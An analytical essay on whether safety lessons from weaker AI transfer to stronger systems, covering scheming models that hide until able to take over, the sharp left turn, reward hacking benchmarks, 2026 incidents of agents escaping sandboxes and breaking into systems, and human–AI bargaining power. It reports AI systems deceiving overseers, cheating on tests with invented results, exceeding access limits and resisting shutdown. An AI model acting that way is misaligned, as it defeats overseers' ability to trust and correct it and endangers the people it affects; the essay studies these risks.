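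Whether the failures of weaker systems teach how to handle stronger ones depends on how the systems work. An American hairdryer may burn out in Sydney, where the voltage is about twice as high, but a wristwatch keeps time just as well there. Someone who knows how the two devices work can predict this without making the trip. For an AI system, the relevant difference might be having the option to take over. One participant in the discussion of Barak's essay thought it obvious that this would matter, because a system that can confidently take over has an incentive to defect that weaker systems mostly lack. This argument is strong for a system that refrains from attacking because it expects to lose, but much weaker for one that would refuse at any odds. The dispute is therefore partly about which kind of system training produces, and experiments on weaker systems can help answer that.

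In 2022 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accused Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before that try. The first claim doesn't imply the second. Christiano accepted that there would be a critical try but expected people to learn a lot from experiments before it.

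Yudkowsky now says that earlier experience helps, and that without it Mars Observer would have failed sooner and worse. But he claims that NASA had not learned enough, and that AI developers, who understand their systems far less well than NASA understood space, won't have learned enough either.

In *More Was Possible*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Clara Collier argued that people will have more than one shot at aligning a superintelligence if AI progress is continuous. The researcher and novelist Max Harms answered in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) with the example of an asteroid discovered too late for a second attempt at deflecting it. Engineers' knowledge of spacecraft would be relevant, but they would still have one shot. By the same reasoning, a failed takeover attempt by an AI system may provide useful information, but the people who stopped it have gained experience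 with a system too weak to succeed. Harms does think slow progress would help, and he favours policies that slow it down.

Even if both sides accept that people learn something beforehand and that some later failure would be final, they can still disagree about how likely that failure is. A critic of Yudkowsky describes this well in the discussion of *Irretrievability*. Each level of capability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, which people can lower through preparatory work on weaker systems. They can test alignment methods, make the world harder to attack and get useful research out of the AI systems they already have. This repeats for a limited number of rounds, until a catastrophe happens or AI systems exist that can safely manage the rest.

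The chance of avoiding a catastrophe over many generations of AI depends on how quickly people learn to reduce the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the first dangerous generation has a one in three chance of causing a catastrophe. If every later generation carries the same risk, independently, the chance of getting through ten of them is below 2 percent. If people learn enough to halve the risk with each generation, the chance of getting through any number of them stays above 46 percent. It therefore isn't enough for Barak to show that people learn something from each generation, or for Yudkowsky to show that the first test is dangerous.

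Another commenter there, who draws on wargames at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines "first" and "critical" separately in the phrase "first critical try". A try is critical if failure would be unacceptable, and the more it differs from earlier tries, the more it counts as a first. Sending new astronauts to the space station in a capsule design that has already made ten safe trips is critical, but hardly a first try. Launching a rocket into orbit when nothing has previously left the atmosphere is very much a first try.

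The commenter thinks an ordinary project with one first critical try might succeed two times in three. With two such tries, the chance that at least one fails would be 56 percent if they were independent, but could be as low as 33 percent if both would fail for the same reason. The commenter expects several such tries, made by companies racing each other, which lowers the odds of success a good deal further.

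The same distinction suggests two remedies. Realistic tests make using a system less of a first try, provided that the system can't tell them from real use. Monitoring, several layers of protection and payments to AI systems for cooperating could make a failure survivable, so that the try is no longer critical. Yudkowsky would call such measures wings on an aeroplane, which work against gravity without abolishing it. That's fair, but wings do keep aeroplanes in the air, and we can ask how much any particular safeguard reduces the danger.

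### Crossing the gap in small steps

Humans may not have to align much stronger AI systems themselves. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025) proposes that humans align a system about as capable as a human researcher, which then aligns a slightly stronger one, and so on, so that no system has to align one vastly smarter than itself. As AI systems get harder to check, more AI labour also becomes available to check them.

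Suppose developers can trust a system with research tasks that take a human expert 12 months, and they ask it to build one they can trust with 24-month tasks. The weaker system could still judge the stronger one's work. Many copies of the 12-month system could examine different parts of a 24-month project. They could also write forecasting questions from historical data and withhold the answers, which would let them grade predictions they could not have made themselves.

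This is the best reply to the claim that alignment has to survive one enormous change of conditions. The first system in the chain does research tasks much like those it trained on, and nobody gives it control of an army to use as it thinks best. The essay also argues that this system needn't be perfectly aligned, because a system that follows instructions on some tasks could build one that follows them on more.

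That depends on whether errors shrink or grow as they pass along the chain. Suppose each generation inherits r times the previous generation's misalignment and adds one unit of its own. If r is 0.5, misalignment never exceeds 2 units. If r is 1.1, it passes 57 units after 20 generations and keeps growing. The total stays bounded only if r is below 1, but the first few generations would look rather similar in these two examples, with totals of 1.75 and 3.31 units after three.

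A critic of the essay gives reasons to fear that r is above 1. Training can reward only what an overseer can recognise. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it were holding a ball, because the human graders could not tell the difference from their camera angle. Something similar could happen when AI systems judge one another's alignment research. The critic adds that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks, where a computer can check whether the model has altered the tests. There is no comparable check on an argument that a successor will be safe.

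The essay replies that humans only have to start the chain. They need a system that follows instructions on one-year research tasks after training on similar tasks, which is a far smaller leap than trusting a superintelligence with the world. But if that system already schemes, every later step gives it more influence.

### Systems that hide before they can win

A commenter on Barak's essay gives the most precise version of the worry about weaker systems. Let X be the capability level above which scheming AI systems can reliably wait undetected, and let Y be the level at which AI systems together could take over. If Y is far above X, researchers can study scheming systems only below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y.

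Even smooth growth in capability between X and Y would not fill this gap in the evidence. Suppose models at Y can do tasks 16 times as long as models at X can. If task length keeps quadrupling every year, as METR's measurements suggest, developers would release new models for two years and see no scheming, whether or not the models were schemers. Barak's growing series of failures would stop when developers most needed it.

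The schemers that researchers can catch may also be poor guides to those they can't. A system that hides its aims badly could differ from a good hider in other ways, such as being impulsive or misjudging how closely people are watching. Experiments just below X could also mislead researchers about whether a training method reduces scheming. Suppose researchers catch six in ten schemers there. The number of catches would halve if a method halved the number of schemers, but also if it left that number unchanged and made each schemer half as likely to be caught. Researchers could easily adopt a method that teaches concealment and count it as a success.

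Commercial pressure could produce the same result without any experiment. One participant in the thread describes a cycle in which a company notices a form of misbehaviour, invests too little in understanding it and finds it is hurting the product. The company then applies a patch that reduces the misbehaviour without removing its cause. The next model is more usable, its remaining misalignment is harder to detect, and the company scales it up.

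Barak in effect argues that the capability AI systems need to hide their scheming reliably is not far below the capability they need to attack successfully. Hiding reliably means hiding in every copy, every conversation and every job over several years, and present models make mistakes at everything. That makes a long gap between the two levels less likely, but a slip is useful only if somebody recognises it, and it might look like any of the odd mistakes people see AI systems make all the time. During a long gap, schemers would also have to be willing to leave the attack to their successors, which is less likely if their successors' aims conflict with their own.

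The most direct way to narrow the gap is to raise X, so that a system has to be more capable before it can hide. Better tools for reading a model's internal activity would help, since a system that controls its words may not control its internal states. Researchers could also try to train schemers whose aims conflict, because these would be more likely to take risks or accept a deal in return for confessing. They would need a variety of capable models, which are expensive to make, and the results might not transfer to schemers that arise by accident.

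Defenders can also raise Y by protecting computer networks, laboratories and factories so that a takeover requires more capability. This postpones the danger but widens the gap between X and Y. More generations of AI would then pass through the range in which a clean record means very little, and developers might be relying on those systems for their safety research.

Barak agreed in the thread that scheming and collusion are among the harder problems to study. He still expects current and upcoming models to yield useful insights, even if one is that the problem gets worse with scale. One author of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, said the most valuable kind of warning would be an AI system that schemed against its own company, took control of its data centre or won its leaders' trust, and caused further trouble before anyone caught it. If that happened several times before any system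 could succeed, people would have real practice. The author expects progress to be fairly continuous but too fast for this to happen.

### What the failures of 2026 taught

None of the failures that developers reported in 2026 came close to that, but they were more serious than leaked data or rude chatbots, which is roughly what Barak's view predicts. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a British government test. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal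 evaluations.

Developers also improved their models. Anthropic placed several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often each used credentials or files from outside it. According to Help Net Security's report on the release of Mythos 5.2 in November, Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. Barak can fairly cite this as learning from failure, because a serious fault appeared in a model that could still do only limited harm and was much rarer in a more capable successor.

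A lower rate of violations doesn't necessarily mean less risk, though. If Mythos 5.2 did ten times as much work as Mythos 5 in equally tempting situations, the number of violations would fall by only a fifth, and a more capable model can do more damage with each one. Since Mythos 5.2 often suspects that it is being tested, some of the improvement could also be the kind of false success described in connection with thresholds X and Y. The sandbox figures alone aren't enough to determine how much.

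Yudkowsky can cite what happened after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and tightened security, but in September another of its models got past its network isolation by a different route. As with Mars Observer, knowing more about earlier faults did not reveal the next one. Unlike the Mars Observer team, however, OpenAI could stop training again, tighten its controls and carry on. Barak would say iteration is meant to work this way, and he is right about failures of this size.

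The smallest of the incidents is in some ways the most worrying for anyone who relies on early warnings. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, and it did no great harm. But Fortune and The Business Times reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". There is no sign that the model tried to conceal the tip. If a developer can take weeks to notice and report a failure that the model apparently didn't hide, Barak's argument that schemers would give themselves away holds only with much better monitoring than Anthropic had in July.

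These incidents are also weak evidence about the central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares. Workarounds and careless attacks show that training has not made models reliably respect limits, which supports the view that alignment is hard. But neither these failures nor the successful repairs show whether a model would behave well for years and then turn on people once it could win, because none of these models had a realistic chance of taking over. Successful repairs should raise confidence that the next repair will work, but less so the more the next system differs from the last.

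The pauses are better evidence about companies than about AI systems. In the wargames at the AI Futures Project, AI systems warned their chief executives that they could not reliably align the next generation and needed to slow down, but the executives overruled them because of competition. The commenter who describes this thinks a real company might agree to stop for a month but never for a year. OpenAI twice stopped some of its most valuable work over failures that had killed nobody, so a small failure can be enough to make a company act, but both pauses were short. At METR's rate of growth, the length of task that AI systems can complete increases by about 5 percent in two weeks. Two weeks may be long enough to close a hole in a sandbox, but finding out why a model looks for holes, and whether a fix would last in a much stronger successor, is likely to take far longer.

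## Whether trained behaviour survives a growth in capability

A fix for one model's misbehaviour is useful in the long run only if it still works on a more capable successor. In the argument from before and after, the system's aims were wrong all along, and it became dangerous when it gained the opportunity to win. Behaviour can also change because the agent changes. A new employee may follow the safety manual because he knows no other way to do the job. Ten years later he knows several, and whether he still follows the manual depends on why he followed it before.

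A system that behaves well after training may not do so once it is more capable, though developers often expect it to. If greater capability only makes lapses somewhat more common, the change is one of degree, and more training can compensate. The change is one of kind if the good behaviour depended on the system being able to find few alternatives. More training of the same sort would then reinforce good behaviour only in situations where the system already behaves well.

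### The sharp left turn

A skill or habit generalises when it carries over to situations unlike those in training. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares argues that capabilities generalise further than alignment. He expects that some AI system will eventually master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its greatest feats, and that the restraint its developers trained into it will fail at the same time. He calls this the sharp left turn.

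His reason is that training on almost any task pushes a system towards accurate reasoning, because a false belief or a bad inference causes mistakes in chess, chemistry and business alike. But a system can reason equally well in pursuit of many different goals, and nothing comparable pushes it towards the goals its developers intend. Some trained habits, such as letting people switch the system off, also get in the way of almost any goal, so a better reasoner has more reason to find a way round them.

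Soares imagines a company that trains its AI in video games to let certain characters remove it from play, and to answer moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment was easy. After its capabilities grow sharply, the system still applies what it learned about not fooling itself, but it no longer accepts being switched off. The scenario does not require an AI that redesigns itself, since humans far surpassed chimpanzees without being able to redesign their own brains.

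It is hard to say what evidence would count against this view. A model that answers moral questions as well as other questions doesn't reassure Soares, and he is right that knowing the answer differs from acting on it. But he concedes that people who doubt his view now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late, which he calls inconvenient. He writes that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so perhaps could seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a turn, though he can't specify those thresholds in advance. His argument also relies heavily on a single historical example.

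### What human evolution can teach

Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves. It gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire, which worked well enough for spreading genes in the conditions of the time. Humans later came to understand reproduction, but they still didn't eat or have sex in order to spread their genes, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing. They did develop the skills to reach the Moon, although no generation had been selected for rocket engineering.

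The alignment researcher Quintin Pope replied in 2023 that humanity's leap had a cause that AI training lacks. An animal passes on its genes, but nearly everything it has learned is lost when it dies. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or more than 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. If culture preserves even a ten-thousandth of that learning, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times faster through culture than through genes. AI developers have no such store of lost learning to recover, because they already put most of their computing into one large training run and keep the result.

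Pope accepts that progress could still become very fast if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data. But he doesn't expect either to bring such a large gain at once, and he thinks current alignment methods would mostly keep working. He also disputes the lesson about goals. Each person's brain learns afresh from its own surroundings, so the contrast between ancient and modern people compares two different training runs and doesn't show one trained system failing in new conditions.

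In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the dispute, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training but thinks Pope has explained only part of humanity's leap. Besides passing ideas on, people select the good ones and build on them without limit. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data, because they can tell which ideas make sense. Byrnes expects a sharp left turn when AI systems can do all of this unaided in any field.

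He replaces natural selection with Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to leave many descendants. She gives them a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain, tests the humans in Africa and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games, birth control and drugs that suppress the hunger she designed. Human brains have hardly changed, but people have filled the world with options that her tests did not include. Pope's point about separate training runs does not undermine this story, because Ev's design goes into every new brain and still produces behaviour she did not foresee.

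Some writers think Ev should be fairly pleased. Humans have not died out, most still want children, and their descendants might settle other planets, but birth rates in most countries are well below replacement. Byrnes answers that Ev is fictional and could have had any of several goals, so nobody can say whether she succeeded. He draws on the story because Ev was surprised, which is enough to undermine a developer's inference that behaviour will stay as it was.

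### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Pope and another researcher, Beren Millidge, argue the opposite, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. As Byrnes summarises their argument, people find it easier to judge an outcome than to bring it about. Byrnes, for example, does not know how to make a super-plague, but he knows he is against it. An AI system could therefore learn people's preferences about things nobody can do yet and follow them once it can do those things, asking people if it is unsure.

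The two claims conflict less than they seem to. Optimists argue that a system with a robust wish to be helpful can apply that wish almost anywhere, while pessimists doubt that the wish will be robust once the system keeps revising its own ideas and discovering new options. Testing how well a model understands human preferences can't settle this disagreement, because both sides expect it to understand them well.

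Much then depends on supervision. Ev was away for 100,000 years, but developers can watch their systems, inspect their internal activity and restate what they want after each discovery. With this oversight, each new situation is a small step from one that somebody has already checked. Byrnes considers this difference important but is still mostly pessimistic, partly because he expects developers to build systems that work things out without human involvement at every step. An AI chief executive, for example, would be of little use if it couldn't handle problems nobody had predicted.

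In January 2025, Byrnes judged that public models hardly had this ability to build on their own conclusions. They could keep what they worked out only within a single session, or after developers retrained them. Agents have since found cruder ways to accumulate knowledge, such as the notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another before the Hugging Face break-in. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested how lasting memory affects behaviour by letting models keep a memory from one text game to the next. Once a model had started to cheat, it tended to cheat again. Remembering useful tricks is much simpler than doing open-ended science, but it lets behaviour drift without further training.

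### Whether abilities jump

How sharp a left turn would be depends partly on whether abilities arrive suddenly. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of apparent cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a test of short sums, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply from that size.

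It is also risky to rely on what a model cannot do, because a later model may be able to do it. Even the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on a test of word meanings. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, later beat chance on the test at 540 billion parameters. Size did not reliably predict ability either. On 14 other tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance where two models more than twice as large had not.

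Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the scoring creates the jumps. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first. If a model gets each token, or chunk of text, right with probability p, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with a probability of about pᴸ, so a steady rise in p can look like a sudden jump in the exact-match score.

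Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems by counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers, and the sudden leap in performance became a smooth improvement with model size. When they added more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero did slightly better than chance. They also produced apparent leaps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

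Wei and colleagues had already noticed that exact matching can hide gradual gains, but they doubted that this explained all the jumps, since some also appeared on multiple-choice tests. Later work gives them some support. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on exam questions began to improve only when a model's training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell below a certain point. This held even when answers were scored by the probability the model gave to the right one, which can rise smoothly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports discontinuous changes under continuous measures.

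Part of the disagreement over whether abilities emerge suddenly may come from averaging. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that results can fall into two clusters depending on the random numbers that start a training run. The average over many runs could then rise gradually even though each run either acquires the ability or doesn't. A company that trains one enormous model gets only one run, so its model could gain the ability suddenly even if the average rises smoothly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, still treats the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Probably many, but not all, of the reported jumps came from how the abilities were scored.

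### A task of 32 steps

Even if every jump came from scoring, defenders would still have to decide which score to worry about. One example is a task of 32 steps, all of which must succeed. A model has already carried out an attack of that length. The last column of the table shows what happens if the agent notices a failed step and can retry it once.

| Success at each step | Whole task, no retries | Whole task, one retry per step |
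|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 27% |
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 98% | 52% | 99% |

When the success rate per step rises from 90 to 98 percent, the average number of correct steps in a 32-step task rises only from 28.8 to 31.4, while the success rate for the whole task rises from 3 to 52 percent. Harm depends on completing the whole task, since a thief who opens only 31 of the 32 locks on the way to a vault steals nothing. The jump in harm is therefore real even though the underlying skill grew smoothly. Partial credit can also overstate a model's ability. If the right total is 2,250, an answer of 9,250 has three of four digits correct but is wrong by 7,000.

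The smooth score is a much better warning, however. Testers who ran 20 trials of the whole task at 90 percent per step would see no success about half the time, and might conclude that the model couldn't do it. If they had recorded each step, they would know that a modest improvement would make the model dangerous. Schaeffer and colleagues' result therefore helps defenders who measure success at each step, but it doesn't justify inferring safety from a score of zero.

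This calculation assumes that steps fail independently. In practice errors may cluster, which makes complete success more likely for the same average success rate per step. Retries have a larger effect. At 90 percent per step, an alarm that prevents any second attempt cuts the attacker's chance from 72 percent to 3 percent. But if the attacker can start again unnoticed, 100 such attempts give about a 97 percent chance of at least one success. An agent's unreliability protects a network only if failed attempts have consequences for the attacker.

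The same arithmetic applies to restraint. A model that stayed within its limits at 99.9 percent of steps, however capable it became, would complete 78 percent of 250-step tasks without a violation, 37 percent of 1,000-step tasks and only 2 percent of 4,000-step tasks. Its trained behaviour would be as reliable as ever at each step, yet nearly all of the longest tasks would include a violation. If the number of steps in a task quadruples every year, developers have to cut the violation rate per step to a quarter each year to keep the share of tasks without a violation from falling. That is a demanding change in degree, but better training could in principle keep up with it.

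### Better agents and a flawed reward

The restraint in that example was assumed to stay constant. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how agents' behaviour changes as they become more capable when the reward used to train them is slightly wrong. They wrote nine flawed rewards across four simulations (road traffic, an epidemic, an Atari game and insulin treatment for diabetes), trained agents on them by reinforcement learning, and scored the agents on what the designer actually wanted. The agents' neural networks varied in size by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand.

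In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled some cars that had to join a busy highway. The designer wanted short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger ones learned to stop on the ramp and never merge. Some invented numbers show why stopping earns a higher reward. If 20 cars slow from 30 to 28 metres per second to let one car in, the average speed of all 21 is 28. If that car stays on the ramp, it never finishes its journey, but the other 20 continue at 30 and the average is 28.6.

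Pan and colleagues found that the intended score fell as networks grew for five of the nine flawed rewards. In four of those five, the fall was sharp and came at a certain size, when the agent switched to a different strategy. Longer training, finer control or better information also tended to lower the score in the cases they tried. They conclude that extending a trend from weaker agents is not enough to ensure safety. They also tested automatic detectors, which compared each agent's choices with those of a smaller, trusted one. Some detectors did well on particular tasks, but each did about as well as guessing, or worse, on at least one.

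These results resemble the sharp left turn in one respect, which is that weak agents behaved well only because they had not found a better way to earn the reward. But no agent stopped behaving well as it grew. Pan and colleagues trained a new agent at each size, and every one pursued the reward it was given. The reward was flawed from the start, and only the larger networks learned to exploit the flaw. More training on the same reward would make the problem worse, whereas rewarding shorter journeys would fix it.

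The count of failures also needs care, because three of the four sharp falls came from traffic simulations and some of the failures are debatable. In the epidemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both infections and average restrictions low, but it ignored the political cost. In the diabetes simulation, the agent protected the patient's health at greater expense than a poor patient might choose. Some people would prefer these agents to the intended ones. In the Atari game, larger networks generally did better on both the flawed reward and the true one. Greater capability made results worse only where the agent was able to find behaviour that raised the flawed reward and lowered the true one.

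### Misbehaviour in recent models

Measurements on language models since 2025 have given mixed results. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder where the agents could easily cheat, for example by copying the expected answers or editing the tests. In a May 2026 revision, they report that more capable models cheated less among Anthropic's reasoning models. They found no significant trend over time across all developers. Newer Claude models also behaved better in AISI's hacking scenarios, although awareness of testing may explain part of the improvement.

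A fixed set of problems can understate a better model's tendency to cheat, because the model needs to cheat on fewer of them. Suppose a model cheats on 30 percent of the problems it can't solve honestly and never on the rest. If it can't solve half the problems, it cheats on 15 percent of the set. A successor with the same tendency that can't solve a tenth of them will cheat on 3 percent. If users then give the successor harder work, half of which it can't solve, the rate returns to 15 percent. Gabor and colleagues say they can't rule out that cheating has merely moved to harder tasks, and there is a hint of this in their data. Nine of their problems had faulty tests that rejected some correct answers. OpenAI's Codex wrote the expected answers into its code on four of those nine, compared with one of the other 145.

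Other experiments varied the difficulty directly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* reports that cheating rose with difficulty for most of the five models it tested, in most of its games. Instructions to obey the rules reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) found that models with cheating rates near zero on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman takes this to suggest that their training holds only while they can find an honest solution. If so, the behaviour developers see depends on how hard the task is relative to the model's ability, and a more capable model is safer only until people give it harder tasks.

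Thaman's largest difference was between two DeepSeek models of the same size, with the same architecture and initial training. Developers finished training one mainly with examples to imitate and the other with reinforcement learning. The first cheated at a rate of 0.6 percent and the second at 13.9 percent. Each model did 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of up to seven tasks. If every task in a chain counts, each model did 180 tasks, and the rates correspond to cheating on 1 and 25 of them. In one episode, the second model read the script that would check its work and found that the script never opened the file the model was supposed to produce. The model then submitted an empty file along with invented results. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

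Simple changes to the test environment, such as removing access to files that contained the answers, cut cheating by 88 percent without reducing how often agents succeeded honestly. For agents like these, the problem is still one of degree, because closing loopholes works as long as people can find them before the agent does.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of such tests, advises against pooling their results into one rate and declines to infer any general effect of scale from comparisons between models. That seems right, because models of different sizes usually differ in their training too, and companies often train their best models most carefully. A fairer test would give the same later training to several sizes of one model and adjust the tasks so that each size was unable to solve the same share of them by honest means.

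Even a reliable trend in the number of failures would not show what kind of failures they were. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions at least 30 times and split their errors into bias, which repeats on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. A system with a wrong goal would repeat its errors. Variance made up a larger share of the error the longer models reasoned or acted. In one model family, larger models made fewer errors overall, and their errors became more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more erratic on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues infer that very capable AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

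Consistent errors can keep falling while the share of error due to variance rises, and they can still be too common to ignore. If bias falls from 6 units to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, the share due to variance rises from 40 to 67 percent, although both kinds of error have shrunk. Random errors would tend to spoil a long plan, as the 32-step example shows, so the rising share is somewhat reassuring about takeover. But this result comes from averages over exam questions, coding tasks and safety questionnaires. A capable model can still go wrong in the same way every time in a particular situation, as Mythos 5 did when AISI replayed the July incident.

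## What bargaining power humans keep over capable AI

Even if nobody can be sure what an AI system will want once it is more capable, people may be safe because it needs things from them. AI systems run on chips that people make and electricity that people supply. A system that attacked its suppliers would lose both, and the suppliers could do it a lot of damage. Parties that need each other, or can hurt each other, therefore have reason to avoid conflict, whatever their aims.

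Humans' bargaining power over an AI system depends on what they can withhold from it or make it lose. If the system needs people a little less each year, the change is at first one of degree, because people can accept slightly worse terms or look for new leverage. It becomes a change in kind when the system can do without people and they can do little to harm it. Even before then, the system could have a reason to avoid conflict with people without having a reason to treat them generously.

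### What a peaceful bargain guarantees

Bargaining theory studies how parties divide what they can gain by agreeing. It starts from what each would get if the talks failed, because neither will accept less. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give the example of humans and AI systems competing for resources when a war would destroy a fifth of those resources. If each side has an even chance of winning, it expects 40 percent of the original total from fighting. Both sides prefer any split that gives each more than 40 percent to fighting.

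Now suppose the AI side would win a war nine times in ten. War still destroys a fifth of everything, so the AI side expects 72 percent from fighting and humans expect 8 percent. Both sides still have good reason to avoid that loss, but a peaceful deal would now leave humans with between 8 and 28 percent.

Mohseni, whose work on hidden capabilities came up earlier, is mainly concerned with whether a peaceful bargain leaves humans at least as well off as they were before AI. Biologists call a relationship mutualism when both partners do better than they would without each other. Bargaining guarantees only that each side does at least as well as it would if the talks failed. For humans, that could be much worse than never having built AI.

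### When exchange stops protecting people

In Mohseni's model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. Human welfare rises with the human share, but each addition is worth less than the one before. Before AI, humans have all the resources and their welfare is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. AI makes the resources humans hold more productive, so they need a smaller share to reach the same welfare. This required share, x_h, is 0.2 if resources become five times as productive.

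Human leverage comes from two sources. The first is the AI's dependence on humans. Mohseni writes θ for its independence, the fraction of its normal productivity that it would keep without human cooperation. The second is the cost that humans could impose if talks failed, γ, as a fraction of the most that the AI could produce. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor in Saklakov's model.) An AI that doesn't care about humans will leave them as well off as before only if

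x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

Suppose for now that γ is zero and that the AI could produce 100 units of whatever it wants if it had all the resources and full human cooperation. If θ is 0.5, it produces 50 units alone. If it leaves humans the fifth they need and they cooperate, it produces 80, so it gains from the deal. If θ is 0.9, it produces 90 alone but still only 80 with humans, so it would rather do without them. Once θ passes 0.8, exchange can no longer protect human welfare.

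The condition does not depend on the AI's capability, κ, which is its output per unit of resources. Making the AI ten times as capable turns 50 and 80 into 500 and 800, so the deal is as attractive as before. A highly capable AI that can't keep a chip factory running without people has reason to offer them good terms, while a much less capable one that could run its own supply chain would not.

Capability still matters because it probably raises θ. AI would stop depending on people if it could do all the work they do and robots could make chips and everything needed to make them. Mohseni assumes that independence grows with capability but doesn't prove it, and if new tasks for humans keep appearing, independence may never be complete. It would therefore be useful to measure how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems need still requires people, as Mohseni recommends, because tests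 of a model's skill at mathematics or hacking don't measure this.

The condition also only makes a good deal possible. Suppose humans can keep working with just 5 percent of resources, and failed talks would cost them half their former welfare. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power, perhaps because it is more patient or acts faster, could hold them close to that half even if it depended on them heavily. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of values for the model's parameters. A deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62 percent of them, but an AI that cared nothing for humans actually agreed to one in only 37 percent. (These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities.)

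Mohseni gives two examples of partners that lost their place when the other side stopped needing them. Mitochondria supply energy to the cells they live in, and nearly all complex cells have kept them. But the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* acquired another way to do an essential job that its mitochondrion did, and later lost the mitochondrion. Similarly, most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

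### Comparative advantage

The example of horses is also a problem for the best-known economic argument for optimism, which the economics writer Noah Smith made in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted with clarifications in 2026). Smith accepts that AI may become better than humans at every task, but argues that humans could still have well-paid work.

Suppose a certain amount of computing can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. If the AI sees the patient and the human has no other work, they produce $1,000 in total, but if the human sees the patient and the AI does the engineering, they produce $2,200. The human has a comparative advantage in medicine because the human gives up less than the AI does by practising it. Smith thinks more computing wouldn't remove this advantage, because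 a richer society would find more valuable uses for AI and the cost of diverting it to medicine would rise.

Salib and Goldstein apply the same reasoning to an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. Using computing power to steer repair robots would leave less for finding primes, so the AI may prefer to hire people to maintain its servers and give them vaccine formulas in return.

This works only if the AI runs short of something that people don't also need. Chips meet that condition because people can survive without them, but energy and land do not. Smith acknowledges that if adding energy were enough to increase computing power, it could make economic sense to starve people to build more AI. He doubts that energy will be the only bottleneck, since by one rule of thumb the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, while energy prices have changed little. He also favours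 laws that stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land that people need.

Mohseni answers that comparative advantage shows only that humans add something, so that θ is below 1. To stay as well off as before, humans must add more than they need. If their cooperation adds 5 percent to the AI's output and they need 20 percent of resources, the AI will offer them less than 5 percent. In the model, that leaves them with about a third of their former welfare, even though the trade benefits both sides. Two replies to the economic argument, *On comparative advantage and AGI* and *Why I'm worried about job loss*, similarly object that comparative advantage does not guarantee enough jobs or a decent wage.

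Salib and Goldstein are right that a more capable AI can gain more from each hour of human help, but it could also do more with the land and energy that its human workers use. In Mohseni's model, both amounts grow in proportion to κ, so the gain from human help doesn't grow faster than the value to the AI of the resources those workers use.

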